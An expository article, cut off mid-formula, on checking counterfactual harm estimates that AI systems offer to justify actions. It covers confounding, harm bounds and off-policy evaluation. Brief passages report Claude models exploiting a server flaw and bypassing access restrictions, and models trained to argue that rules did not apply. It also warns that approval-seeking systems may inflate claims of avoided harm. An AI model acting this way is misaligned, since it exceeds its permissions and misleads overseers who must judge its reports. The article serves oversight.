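# Verifying counterfactual harm estimates that AI systems offer to justify their actions

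## What a claim about avoided harm says, and why it cannot be checked directly

A counterfactual claim is a statement about what would have happened under a different action. People commonly use such claims to defend decisions. A surgeon who amputates a leg may say that the patient would otherwise have died, and a city that closes a bridge may say that the bridge would have failed. AI systems now give advice and act on their own, and a system or its developer can likewise defend an action by claiming that the alternative would have done more harm. An overseer, such as a hospital committee, a regulator, a court, or an engineer reviewing an agent's logs, must then accept or reject that justification. The overseer cannot check the claim directly, because the alternative never happened and there is no outcome to observe.

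Statisticians and medical researchers faced this problem long before AI, because they had to work out what a treatment changed. Many of the available checks come from their work.

### The parts of a claim

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to advise on treatment for patients with a dangerous lung infection. The system recommends a drug for all of them, on the grounds that the death rate would fall from 40% to 35%.

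The action here is a policy, meaning a rule for which action to take in each situation. The outcome is death, but the claim gives no time limit, and a drug can reduce deaths within a month without changing deaths within a year. The group is presumably everyone the hospital admits with the infection. The two percentages are the stated probabilities, given without a margin of error.

The remaining part is the baseline, the alternative action or policy against which the claimant measures harm. The claim doesn't state it. The 40% could be the death rate if nobody got the drug, or the death rate under whatever the doctors do at present. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, thought that general discussions of causation neglected the point that a cause has an effect only relative to some other cause. Under the hospital's current practice, in which some patients get the drug and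 some do not, 36% die. The recommendation therefore saves five lives in every hundred compared with giving nobody the drug, but only one in every hundred compared with what the doctors already do. A claimant could honestly quote either figure, but one who wants approval will quote the larger.

### Why nobody can observe the answer

Holland used a framework that he credited mainly to the statistician Donald Rubin. In it, each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(drug) if the patient gets the drug and Y(no drug) if the same patient does not. Both are defined whatever the doctor decides. The effect of the drug on that patient is the difference, Y(drug) − Y(no drug).

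Once the doctor decides, we can see only one of the two values. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference: nobody can observe both values for the same person, so nobody can observe the effect on that person. He emphasized the word "observe" because we may still be able to learn about the missing value, and he identified two general ways to do so.

One way to infer what would have happened otherwise is to assume that things stay the same. In Holland's example, someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on feels sure it would have stayed off otherwise, because the room was dark a moment before. That confidence is justified only if the lamp's behaviour does not depend on when the test happens and the earlier state leaves no trace on the later one. It would not be justified if the lamp had been flickering by itself all evening. The approach fails more thoroughly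 with a fatal infection, since a patient who dies on the drug cannot go back and try the month without it.

The other approach is to estimate the average effect in a population instead of the effect on an individual, which nobody can observe. The average effect equals the average of Y(drug) minus the average of Y(no drug). Researchers can estimate the first average from patients who got the drug and the second from patients who did not. Holland was clear that both approaches rest on assumptions that the data usually cannot test. For the population approach, the assumption concerns how people ended up in one group or the other.

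### A thousand patients

The hospital has records of 1,000 earlier patients. Their doctors chose who got the drug and noted whether each case was severe or mild.

| | Got the drug | Of these, died | No drug | Of these, died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| Mild | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 110 (22%) |

Among severe cases, 60% of the patients who took the drug died, compared with 70% of those who didn't. Among mild cases, the death rate was the same with or without it. The totals in the bottom row make the drug look lethal, with 50% of the patients who took it dying compared with 22% of the others, because doctors gave it mostly to people who were already likely to die.

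This is called confounding, which occurs when a difference between cases affects both which action someone took and how the case turned out. If severity is the only confounder, the remedy is to compare treated and untreated patients of the same severity, then average the results according to each severity group's share of all patients, which here is half. Giving everyone the drug would lead to deaths in 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35% of patients. Giving it to nobody would lead to deaths in 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. Those are the system's two figures, so its unstated baseline was giving nobody the drug.

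The same arithmetic shows that the whole gain comes from severe cases, a fact left out of the recommendation. Treating only those cases would also bring deaths to 35%, so the figures, even if correct, give no reason to treat the mild ones.

The estimate depends heavily on the condition about severity. Suppose doctors withheld the drug from severe patients who looked too frail to tolerate it, and nobody recorded their frailty. The 100 severe patients who went without the drug might then have had a 70% death rate with or without it, and the 400 who got it might have had a 60% death rate either way. The drug would do nothing and the true death rate would be 36% under any policy, but every number in the table would stay the same.

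Comparing similar cases also requires overlap, meaning that every action the proposed policy would take must sometimes have been taken in similar recorded cases. The table meets this requirement because some severe patients went without the drug and some mild ones received it. If the doctors had treated all 500 severe cases, the hospital would have no record of untreated severe patients, and any estimate of their death rate without the drug would be an extrapolation.

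These conditions decide whether the answer is identified, meaning that unlimited data of the kind available, combined with the stated assumptions, would allow only one answer. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, shows that the average effect is identified when the recorded characteristics account for all the confounding and overlap holds. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, restate a standard theorem for processes that involve several decisions over time. If there is any chance that the people in the records acted differently from the sequence of actions in question, even infinitely many records cannot by themselves establish what that sequence would have led to. Without further assumptions, more data of the same kind would therefore not help the hospital distinguish the effect of a useful drug from the effect of hidden frailty.

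The assumption of no hidden confounding is reasonable in some settings. It holds in a randomised trial because treatment is assigned by chance, regardless of how frail the patient is. Cornish and colleagues say the assumption is also reasonable when the recorded state and the action fully determine what happens next, as may be roughly true in some low-level engineering. They regard it as widely accepted that the assumption rarely holds for typical records of processes that involve chance.

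Identifying an effect also doesn't remove the uncertainty from a small sample. Only 100 severe patients went without the drug. Even if severity is the only confounder, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the five-point fall in deaths runs from roughly an 11-point fall to a 1-point rise. The system did not report the sample size, the assumption about confounding, or the interval with its claim.

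### What an average leaves open

With no hidden confounding and enough patients to make the percentages exact, the hospital knows how many people would die under each policy. It still does not know what the drug did to any particular patient, or how many patients the drug would kill who would have lived without it. People easily confuse these claims because the phrase "the drug prevents deaths" can be used for all of them.

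In a hypothetical group of 100 severely ill patients, 60 die if everyone gets the drug and 70 die if no one does. At least two drugs with quite different effects could produce those numbers.

| Fate of the patient | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Lives only with the drug | 10 | 40 |
| Lives only without the drug | 0 | 30 |
| Lives either way | 30 | 0 |
| Dies either way | 60 | 30 |
| Total deaths with the drug | 60 | 60 |
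| Total deaths without the drug | 70 | 70 |

Suppose that, out of 100 patients, drug A saves ten and harms none, while drug B saves forty and kills thirty. The two drugs have the same average effect, and every death rate a hospital could measure would be the same for both. But they differ in the fraction harmed, which is the share of people who do worse under the action than they would have done under the baseline. That fraction is zero for drug A and 30% for drug B.

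A perfect randomised trial would not distinguish the two drugs either, because it measures the death rate in each arm, and both drugs give the same pair of rates. Kallus makes the point with an online experiment in which 50% of users shown the old page click, and so do 50% of those shown the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half of the users to click and stopped the other half from clicking. He concludes that a change with zero average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless.'"

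It is even harder to determine what would have happened to one person. Suppose a severe patient took the drug and died, and her family asks whether she would have lived without it. Under drug A, the answer is certainly no. Under drug B, 30 of the 60 patients who die on the drug would have survived without it, so the chance that she would have lived is one in two. The hospital cannot determine from death rates alone which answer to give. Whether a small average gain can justify harming a large fraction of patients is also a moral question, and the competing formal definitions of harm lead to different answers.

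An overseer therefore has to know which claim the AI system is making before asking for evidence. A good trial can support "deaths would fall by five points", but it supports "this patient would have died anyway" or "the drug harms no one" much less than it appears to.

### Where such claims arise

Claims about clinical advice are mostly about averages, since hospitals adopt policies and count deaths. Claims about automated driving can also be about single events. For example, after one of its driverless taxis struck a pedestrian, Waymo argued that a human driver in the same spot would have done worse. That claim compares what happened to one person with what would have happened under an imagined driver, so it depends heavily on how alert that driver is assumed to be.

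The same problem arises with language-model agents, which browse websites and run commands on a user's behalf, though the claims are less precise. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have, or worked around a token or fee that restricted access to data. Anthropic assesses that the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. This is also a counterfactual claim, since "impact" means a difference from what would have happened had the model not acted, but it comes without a stated outcome measure or probability. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations and some detail, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their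 systems. These are good reasons, but without that information an outside reader cannot redo the assessment. The government agencies involved are better placed to do so because Anthropic notified each of them.

Developers may also want their models to reason about counterfactuals before acting. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, lists eight considerations for deciding how much weight a potential harm deserves. One is "the counterfactual impact of Claude's actions", with freely available information as the example. The implied baseline is a user who finds the same facts elsewhere. Anthropic applies the idea to a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed, reasoning that answering adds little risk because the information is easy to find and useful for safety.

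The document does not treat this consideration as decisive. If the user asks for detailed instructions for making the gas, Anthropic wants Claude to be more hesitant, even if the instructions are available elsewhere. The document also says that refusing, which is the baseline here, is not automatically safe. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its responses are "more like policies than individual choices". The question then becomes what would happen on average across everyone who might plausibly ask, rather than what this particular user would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe. Claude still has to use its own judgement to weigh these considerations.

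Anthropic's constitution for Claude rules out counterfactual justifications entirely for a short list of actions. For example, Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even if doing so would prevent someone else from carrying out a much more dangerous biological weapons attack. Anthropic acknowledges that this has unattractive implications in some cases, and accepts them for the sake of predictability.

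### The claimant's interest in the verdict

The party that makes a claim about avoided harm usually gains if the overseer believes it. A developer keeps its product on the market, and a system trained on approval or on finishing its task earns reward when its justification gets the action approved. Later events often expose false claims by interested parties, as when a contractor promises a dry cellar and it floods the next winter. But when a claimant doubles the harm that an action supposedly avoided, the outcome that would expose the exaggeration never happens.

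Estimates of avoided harm can be too favourable even when they are made in good faith. If a system roughly estimates the harm that each of twenty possible actions would avoid, then picks the action with the highest estimate, that estimate will tend to be too high, because overestimating an action's benefit makes it more likely to be picked. The claimant also chooses the baseline, and often the outcome and the group. As in the hospital example, an unstated baseline alone can make one life saved in a hundred look like five.

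*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) offers some evidence of how language models argue when reward favours the wrong action. Researchers used reinforcement learning to reward models for misbehaving, and a separate model labelled the reasoning before each harmful answer. After 120 training steps, 92% of the harmful answers from models that had earlier gone through character training (training meant to instil a stable set of traits) followed an argument that the relevant rule did not apply. The figure was 34% for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which often gave no justification at all. The experimenters deliberately rewarded misbehaviour, and the arguments concerned the scope of a rule rather than estimates of harm. Still, it would be surprising if a model under similar pressure did not find a convenient estimate when one would win it permission to act. Anthropic warns of a similar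 risk in the constitution, that Claude may convince itself, through a series of plausible-looking steps, that some unusual action is justified.

A claimant who stands to gain from an estimate can still be right. If severity is the only confounder, the hospital system's two percentages follow from the records, no matter who benefits from their acceptance. The overseer can remove some of the claimant's choices by fixing the baseline, the outcome and the group before any estimate comes in. The list of confounders is harder to fix in advance because it has to include things that nobody wrote down.

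## What theory says about harm and the limits of data

An overseer has to settle what counts as harm in order to fix the baseline, the outcome and the group in advance. The most widely accepted definition is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turned this account into a formula so that AI systems could weigh harm when choosing what to do.

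### A formula for harm

Suppose an agent took action a in circumstances x, and outcome y followed. Write ā for the baseline action and U for a number measuring how well off the person is. The harm is then

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the baseline might have produced. Each of these outcomes has a probability, given what actually happened. If it would have left the person better off, the difference counts towards the harm, and otherwise it adds nothing. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Averaging over the outcomes an action might have gives its expected harm, which an agent can work out before acting. If survival is all that matters, expected harm is the same number as the fraction harmed.

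Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% live. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so again 80% live. Nobody who takes treatment 1 would have done better without it, so its expected harm is 0. Half of the 20% whom treatment 2 kills would have survived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1.

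Richens and colleagues also prove that the difference in expected utility between an action and the baseline equals the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm. Both treatments raise the probability of survival by 0.3 over no treatment. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between them, and will accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit. To correct this, Richens and colleagues propose subtracting λ times the harm from the utility, where λ expresses how averse to harm the agent should be.

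"Counterfactual Harm" applies its method to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials, with a zero dose as the baseline. In this model, a dose slightly below the one with the best average effect reduces expected harm by 90% and the effect by only 2%.

But the harm figures depend on more than death rates. The 0.1 for treatment 2 assumes that it is equally likely to kill patients whether or not they would have recovered untreated. If it killed only patients who would have died anyway, its expected harm would be 0, and if it killed only those who would have recovered, 0.2. Survival would be 80% in all three cases. Richens and colleagues get a single figure by assuming a known structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes and random noise. So when a developer quotes an expected harm, the overseer needs to see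 the model behind it and ask what supports the assumptions that death rates can't confirm.

### Choosing the baseline

Richens and colleagues require the user to supply the baseline, much as a trial needs a control group, and offer no general method for choosing it. In their examples, the choice depends on people's duties. A passer-by with no duty of care who leaves a sick stranger untreated does no harm, because the natural baseline is leaving him untreated. If a doctor leaves a patient untreated when the guidelines require treatment 1, and the patient dies, the natural baseline is treatment 1, which would have saved that patient with a probability of 60%.

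To see how much the verdict can change, suppose treatment 2 kills only the one patient in five who has a certain allergy. The allergy is unrelated to how the patient would otherwise have fared, and a blood test detects it. An AI system recommends treatment 2 for everyone without testing.

| Baseline | Survive under baseline | Harmed by the recommendation | Benefited | Change in survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
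| No treatment | 50% | 10% | 40% | +30 points |
| Treatment 1 for everyone | 80% | 16% | 16% | 0 |
| Present practice, if that is treatment 2 for everyone | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| A careful doctor, who tests and gives allergic patients treatment 1 | 96% | 16% | 0% | −16 points |

The recommendation and its results are the same in every row. A developer could truthfully say that it saves 30 lives in every hundred, or that it harms nobody compared with standard care. An injured patient's lawyer could just as truthfully say that 16 more patients in every hundred die than would with a careful doctor. One weakness of standard care as a baseline is that copying a bad practice never counts as harmful, as the third row shows. A human baseline also leaves room to choose which human to compare against, as with the imagined driver in Waymo's claim.

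For a decision about deployment, the sensible baseline seems to be what would happen without the system, which is seldom nothing. For a question of blame, it is what the agent had a duty to do. The overseer should keep the same baseline from one decision to the next, whichever they pick. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) uses three hypothetical options for latent tuberculosis to show what can go wrong when the baseline changes.

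| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 stay latent |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant disease, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop a less resistant form, 1/6 recover without side effects |

The outcomes, from worst to best, are death, the more resistant disease, the less resistant disease, latent infection and the two kinds of recovery. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. Yet between two thirds and five sixths of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. Similarly, a developer who tested each new version of a system only against the previous one could pass every test for harm and still end up with a version that is worse for most people than the original. Measuring every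 option against one fixed baseline prevents this circular ranking, because each option then gets a single score.

### Objections to the comparative account

Philosophers have described cases in which the comparative account seems to give the wrong answer. Richens and colleagues argue that a causal model resolves these cases, and they discuss three of them.

In the omission problem, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs. He would have been better off with them, so the account seems to imply that she harmed him, although intuitively she only failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues reply that Alice owed Bob nothing, so the baseline is that she keeps the clubs. If she were a shop assistant and Bob had already paid, the baseline would be handing them over, and keeping them would harm him.

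The preemption problem is closer to the excuses an overseer is likely to hear. Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so comparing what happened with what would have happened without Alice's theft shows no harm. The causal reply is to trace the effect of Alice's action along only some paths, holding Eve's actual conduct fixed. Eve stole nothing, so Bob would still have his clubs if Alice had left him alone, and Alice therefore did him direct harm. Her total harm, which allows for Eve's response, is zero. An AI agent that broke into a server could offer the same defence by saying that another attacker would soon have found the flaw.

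Cases of preventing something worse show that direct harm is not always the right measure. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing two. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. Intuitively, Alice harms Bob in the theft but not in the shooting, even though the two cases have the same causal structure. Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting. They accept that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer until someone specifies the kind of harm.

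These replies work, but each gives more discretion to whoever applies the definition. The causal model does not determine whether Alice owed Bob the clubs, or whether her reason for shooting makes total harm the relevant measure. An overseer could reasonably require a claimant to report both direct and total harm and to justify relying on either one.

The rival definitions also have problems. One defines harming people as causing them a bad state such as pain or death. Under that definition, a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings does no harm, because having half a jackpot is not a bad state. The computer scientists Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern instead call an action harmful if it was an actual cause of the person ending up below some default level of well-being.

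Richens and colleagues object with the case of a drowning soldier. His officer stays on the bank, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had swum out, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. The usual test for actual causes lets us suppose that the officer swims out and the second sharpshooter still holds fire. By that test, the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

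### How much harm the data allow

As the example of drugs A and B showed, even a perfect randomised trial can leave the fraction of people harmed unknown. The trial's results do limit what that fraction can be, and simple counting is enough to work out the limits.

Let μ₁ be the share of patients who survive if everyone gets the drug, and μ₀ the share who survive if nobody does. A trial measures both. The patients whom the drug kills would all have lived without it, so their share cannot exceed μ₀. They all die with it, so their share cannot exceed 1 − μ₁ either. Finally, the share killed minus the share saved must equal μ₀ − μ₁, so if the drug lowers survival, it kills at least that many. Together,

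max(0, μ₀ − μ₁) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁).

Kallus proves that these limits are the tightest possible, since every value between them fits the data equally well. When the records divide patients into groups, calculating limits for each group and averaging them, weighted by group size, gives tighter limits for the whole population.

For the hospital's 1,000 patients, take severity as the only confounder, so that the adjusted death rates are correct.

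| | Survive with the drug | Survive without it | Fraction harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, ignoring severity | 65% | 60% | 0 to 35% |
| Severe cases | 40% | 30% | 0 to 30% |
| Mild cases | 90% | 90% | 0 to 10% |
| All patients, using severity | 65% | 60% | 0 to 20% |

If all 1,000 patients took the drug, it might save 50 and kill nobody, or save 250 and kill 200. In both cases deaths fall from 400 to 350. Studying more patients would not narrow this range, because it was already calculated as if the percentages were exact.

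Kallus shows that the range narrows to a single number only if, for almost every patient, the recorded characteristics make the outcome certain under at least one of the two options. Such certainty is rare in medicine. Outcome data can therefore almost never confirm a claim that an action harms nobody, and can refute it only if some recorded group does worse on average under the action.

Recording more about each patient can narrow the limits on the harm rate. In *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, Liang and Wu (2025) prove that splitting patients into finer groups never widens the limits, and that four well-chosen groups are enough to make them as tight as the recorded characteristics allow. Their method uses a machine-learning classifier to form the groups from separate data, then counts survivors in a randomised trial. A poor classifier therefore makes the limits wider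 but doesn't make them false. However, survival rates become unreliable when groups are very small.

Some researchers get a single figure by assuming that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, surviving with the drug is unrelated to surviving without it. For the hospital, this gives 30% × 60% = 18% harmed among severe cases and 90% × 10% = 9% among mild ones, or 13.5% overall. All the added precision over "0 to 20%" comes from this assumption, which no trial can test. Estimates of average outcomes have similar limits when nobody can rule out hidden confounding, and the data then often support only a wide range.

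### Whether individual counterfactuals should guide decisions

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that doctors and patients should still care about the chance that a treatment will harm the individual, and that ordinary records can narrow the range of possible harm that a trial leaves open. In their example, a trial of a drug for a deadly disease gives the same results for men and women, with 49% surviving on the drug and 21% without it. Based on the trial alone, the drug could kill anywhere from none to 21% of either sex. In a survey of people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 70% took it. Among men, 70% survived whether they took it or not. Among women, 27% of those who took it survived, compared with 70% of those who did not.

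Combining the survey with the trial shows exactly how many men the drug saves and how many it kills. In the survey, 70% of men survived after choosing for themselves, so at least 70% would survive under at least one of the two options. Only 21% would survive without the drug, so at least 49% would survive only with it. The trial shows that 49% survive with the drug, so these must be the same men, and no man would survive both with and without it. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills the 21% who would live without it.

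Any woman whom the drug would save either took it and lived or avoided it and died. Those two groups make up 18.9% and 9% of women in the survey, so the drug saves at most 27.9%. The trial's average effect for women, which is the share saved minus the share harmed, is also 27.9 points before rounding, so the share harmed must be zero. Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while a man has a serious decision to make.

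Their argument assumes that the trial and the survey draw on the same population, and that each person's outcome would be the same whether they chose the treatment or a researcher assigned it. They acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on the second assumption, because taking part in a study changes patients' fears and expectations.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call basing treatment decisions on counterfactual harm to individuals "dangerously misguided". A doctor who knows only that a patient is a man cannot tell whether a drug would save or kill him, even if 49% of men survive when all get it and 21% when none do. Choosing the option with the higher survival rate among patients with the same known characteristics saves the most lives possible with that information, so fewer patients survive whenever concern about individual harm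 leads to a different choice.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, set out an alternative definition, interventionist harm, under which a treatment is harmful if patients with the same relevant characteristics do worse on it, on average, than on the alternative. Experiments can measure this directly. Sarvet and Stensrud argue that the definition also fits medical ethics, because a doctor meets the standard of care by choosing either of two equally good treatments, even though some patients would have done better on the other. They warn that if policy-makers give individual harm its own weight, "in general, more people will die", and no later observation could show whether the policy achieved its aim.

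Mueller and Pearl replied that a decision-maker who looked only at averages would miss the danger to men. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answered that the averages had left out useful information about what each man would choose. Combining the trial and the survey gives survival rates for the men who would make each choice.

| | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
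|---|---|---|
| Men who would choose the drug | 70% | 0% |
| Men who would avoid it | 0% | 70% |

Ordinary group averages now show both the danger and who faces it. When men choose for themselves, 70% survive, compared with 49% if everyone takes the drug. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that whenever trial data and records of free choice can properly be combined, one method detects some harm exactly when the other does. They add that the example is peculiar, since these men are extraordinarily good at avoiding the option that would certainly kill them. Without such certainties, the combined data would give only a range for the fraction harmed.

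Sarvet and Stensrud seem to have the stronger argument about what to do for the men. Mueller and Pearl were right that the survey contained valuable information, but it supported a better policy only once someone expressed it as an average for a recognisable group. If doctors who receive AI advice write down what they intend to do before they see the system's recommendation, the records will contain the characteristic that mattered here.

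Their theorem, however, covers only whether the data reveal any harm, not how much. It does not help with drugs A and B, which no trial of survival can distinguish. Suppose an overseer counts each death that a drug causes as twice as bad as a death that it fails to prevent. Drug A, which saves ten people and kills nobody, scores +10. Drug B, which saves 40 and kills 30, scores 40 − 60 = −20, so the overseer should approve A and reject B.

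Researchers also dispute whether such weighting makes sense. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, imagine someone who must fire a gun at himself and can choose between one with six chambers and one with seven, each holding a single bullet. The seven-chamber gun is obviously better. But if the two spins are independent, switching to it "saves" him with probability 6/42 and "kills" him with probability 5/42. If killing him counts twice as much as saving him, the score for switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, which favours keeping the deadlier gun.

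They contrast this with two snakebite antidotes that fail in 1/6 and 1/7 of patients because of unrelated genetic conditions. The arithmetic is the same, but switching antidotes would sacrifice particular people, and reluctance to switch is easier to defend. To fix this, they propose working out each person's chance of survival under each option before applying the extra weight. The seven-chamber gun then ranks higher.

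Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defend the weighting in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They apply nearly the same numbers to a judge's decision whether to impose cash bail. If the outcomes are again independent, bail prevents new arrests for about 14% of defendants and causes them for about 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it could reasonably release defendants, even though more of them would be rearrested on average. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences are consistent as long as they are defined over all potential outcomes, including those that never happen. They also argue that Gelman and Mikhaeil's fix is ambiguous and removes the asymmetry it was meant to keep.

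This answers the charge of incoherence but does not help an overseer apply the weighting. Koch and colleagues explain that data can identify the expected value of such a utility only if the utility is a sum of separate scores, one for each potential outcome. A rule that counts causing a death as worse than failing to prevent one does not have that form. An overseer may adopt the rule on moral grounds, but often cannot tell from outcome data which action is best under it.

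Dawid and Senn doubt that the outcome a patient would have had under a different treatment is real, unless the universe is deterministic. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) offers a compromise that gives counterfactuals a meaning without requiring determinism.

### Limiting harm in decision support

Individual harm is easier to control when someone can later check the right answer. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies a system that helps people classify images by giving them a short list of possible labels, called a prediction set, from which they must choose. The list usually helps by removing wrong answers. The system does harm when someone who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with it, most obviously because the list leaves out the true label.

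Straitouri and colleagues use records of people working alone to estimate how the system would have changed their answers. This lets them estimate harm before anyone uses the system, but it requires an assumption about how people respond to shorter lists. Under the stronger version of that assumption, shortening a list never turns a person's right answer into a wrong one, provided the true label stays on it. The harm rate is then easy to count, as the share of cases in which the person was right alone and the list omits the true label. But no experiment can confirm the assumption, because that would require seeing how the same person answers the same image with two different lists under otherwise identical conditions.

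The weaker assumption is only that people's success rate does not fall when the list gets shorter but still contains the true label. Experimenters can test this by giving lists of different lengths to different people. However, this assumption gives only a range for the harm rate. The lower end is the count just described. The upper end adds every case in which the person was wrong without the system and the true label is on the list, because the system might have helped some of those people while misleading an equal number who would have been right. Straitouri and colleagues found that this range was often wide.

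The method uses past cases with known answers to adjust how readily the system drops labels, so that harm stays below a chosen limit. Under the stronger assumption, with a limit of 5% and 199 past cases, it allows at most nine in which the person was right when working alone and the list omits the true label. The guarantee holds on average over new cases, and only if they come from the same source as the old ones. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad, and the average could hide a higher rate of harm in some groups of people.

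The method was tested on noisy photographs with 16 possible labels, using 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone and 194,407 from 2,751 people using the lists. Under the stronger assumption, every setting that shortened the lists caused some harm. The most accurate setting exceeded a 1% limit on harm, so users had to give up some accuracy to stay within it.

The method works because the true label of a photograph does not depend on what the person or the system does. Anyone who knows the label can mark any answer right or wrong, including one that nobody gave. The hospital cannot check its decisions this way, because whether it was right to withhold the drug from a patient depends on what the drug would have done to her.

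## Evidence from past decisions: estimating a policy that was not followed

The hospital has records of patients whom doctors treated under a different rule. Off-policy evaluation can use these records to estimate how the AI system's rule would have performed. The target policy is the system's recommendation to give everyone the drug, and the logged policy is however the doctors were deciding treatment at the time.

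Developers of systems that recommend treatments depend on this method, because they cannot try an untested policy on patients outside a trial. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies that trained such systems on past records. Three studies tested the trained system in people, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied on historical data alone.

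The estimators below all assume that the records contain every factor that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes, so none of them would detect hidden frailty. Their estimates can be badly wrong even when that assumption holds.

### Reweighting the records

Importance sampling uses the patients who happened to get what the target policy would have given them, and makes each one stand in for similar patients who did not. Write π(a | x) for the probability that the target policy takes action a for a patient with characteristics x, and μ(a | x) for the same probability under the logged policy. Each record gets an importance weight, and the estimate is the weighted average outcome:

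w = π(a | x) / μ(a | x)

V_IS = (1/n) Σ wᵢYᵢ

Doctors gave the drug to 400 of the hospital's 500 severe patients, so μ is 0.8. The target policy always gives it, so π is 1 and each treated severe patient has a weight of 1.25. Doctors treated only 100 of the 500 mild patients, so each of those 100 has a weight of 5. Untreated patients have a weight of 0. The 240 deaths among treated severe patients count as 300, and the 10 among treated mild patients count as 50. The total is 350 deaths in 1,000 patients, or 35%, which matches the earlier answer from comparing patients of the same severity.

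The method requires overlap, because weighting cannot make up for a kind of patient who never got the drug. If only a few patients of some kind got it, the estimate is unstable. If doctors had given the drug to only five mild patients, each would have a weight of 100, and one more or one fewer death among them would change the estimate by ten percentage points.

Weighted importance sampling reduces this instability by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of records:

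V_WIS = Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Weighted importance sampling always gives an estimate between the best and worst outcomes in the records, whereas ordinary importance sampling can produce a death rate above 100%. However, the weighted estimate is somewhat biased in small samples. In the extreme case where only one record has any weight, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

Both versions also need the right μ. Medical records show what doctors did but not how likely they were to do it, so the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities. Suppose a poor model puts the chance that doctors treat a mild case at 10% instead of 20%. Each treated mild patient then has a weight of 10, and the estimated death rate becomes 40% by ordinary importance sampling and 27% by the weighted version. The weights average 1.5, which is a warning sign because correct weights should average about 1. But wrong weights can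 also average about 1. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) showed in experiments that badly calibrated models of the logged policy can make estimates highly inaccurate even in a simple navigation task.

### How many patients the estimate rests on

Effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would carry as much information as the weighted ones:

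ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size for giving everyone the drug is 1,000² / (400 × 1.25² + 100 × 5²) = 320. Half of the 1,000 records have zero weight, and 100 mild patients supply half of the total weight. Treating only severe cases is much closer to what the doctors did. Its effective sample size is 800, because 800 patients got what that policy recommends and all have the same weight.

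A large effective sample size does not guarantee a precise estimate. In *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Dutta, Liu and Tang point out that estimates with the same weights can have different amounts of error when outcomes vary more in one case than in another. In the hospital's records, giving nobody the drug also has an effective sample size of 320, but the 95% margin of error is about 4.7 points, compared with 3.8 for giving it to everyone. The margin is wider because the large weights now fall on untreated severe patients, whose outcomes are harder to predict. Dutta and colleagues also note that effective sample size does not apply to estimators that don't use weights, and they recommend confidence intervals as a better basis for comparison.

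### Predicting outcomes instead

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids weights. It fits a model, Q(s, a), of the total future reward after taking action a in situation s and following the target policy from then on. For each recorded step, the evaluator adjusts the model so that

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

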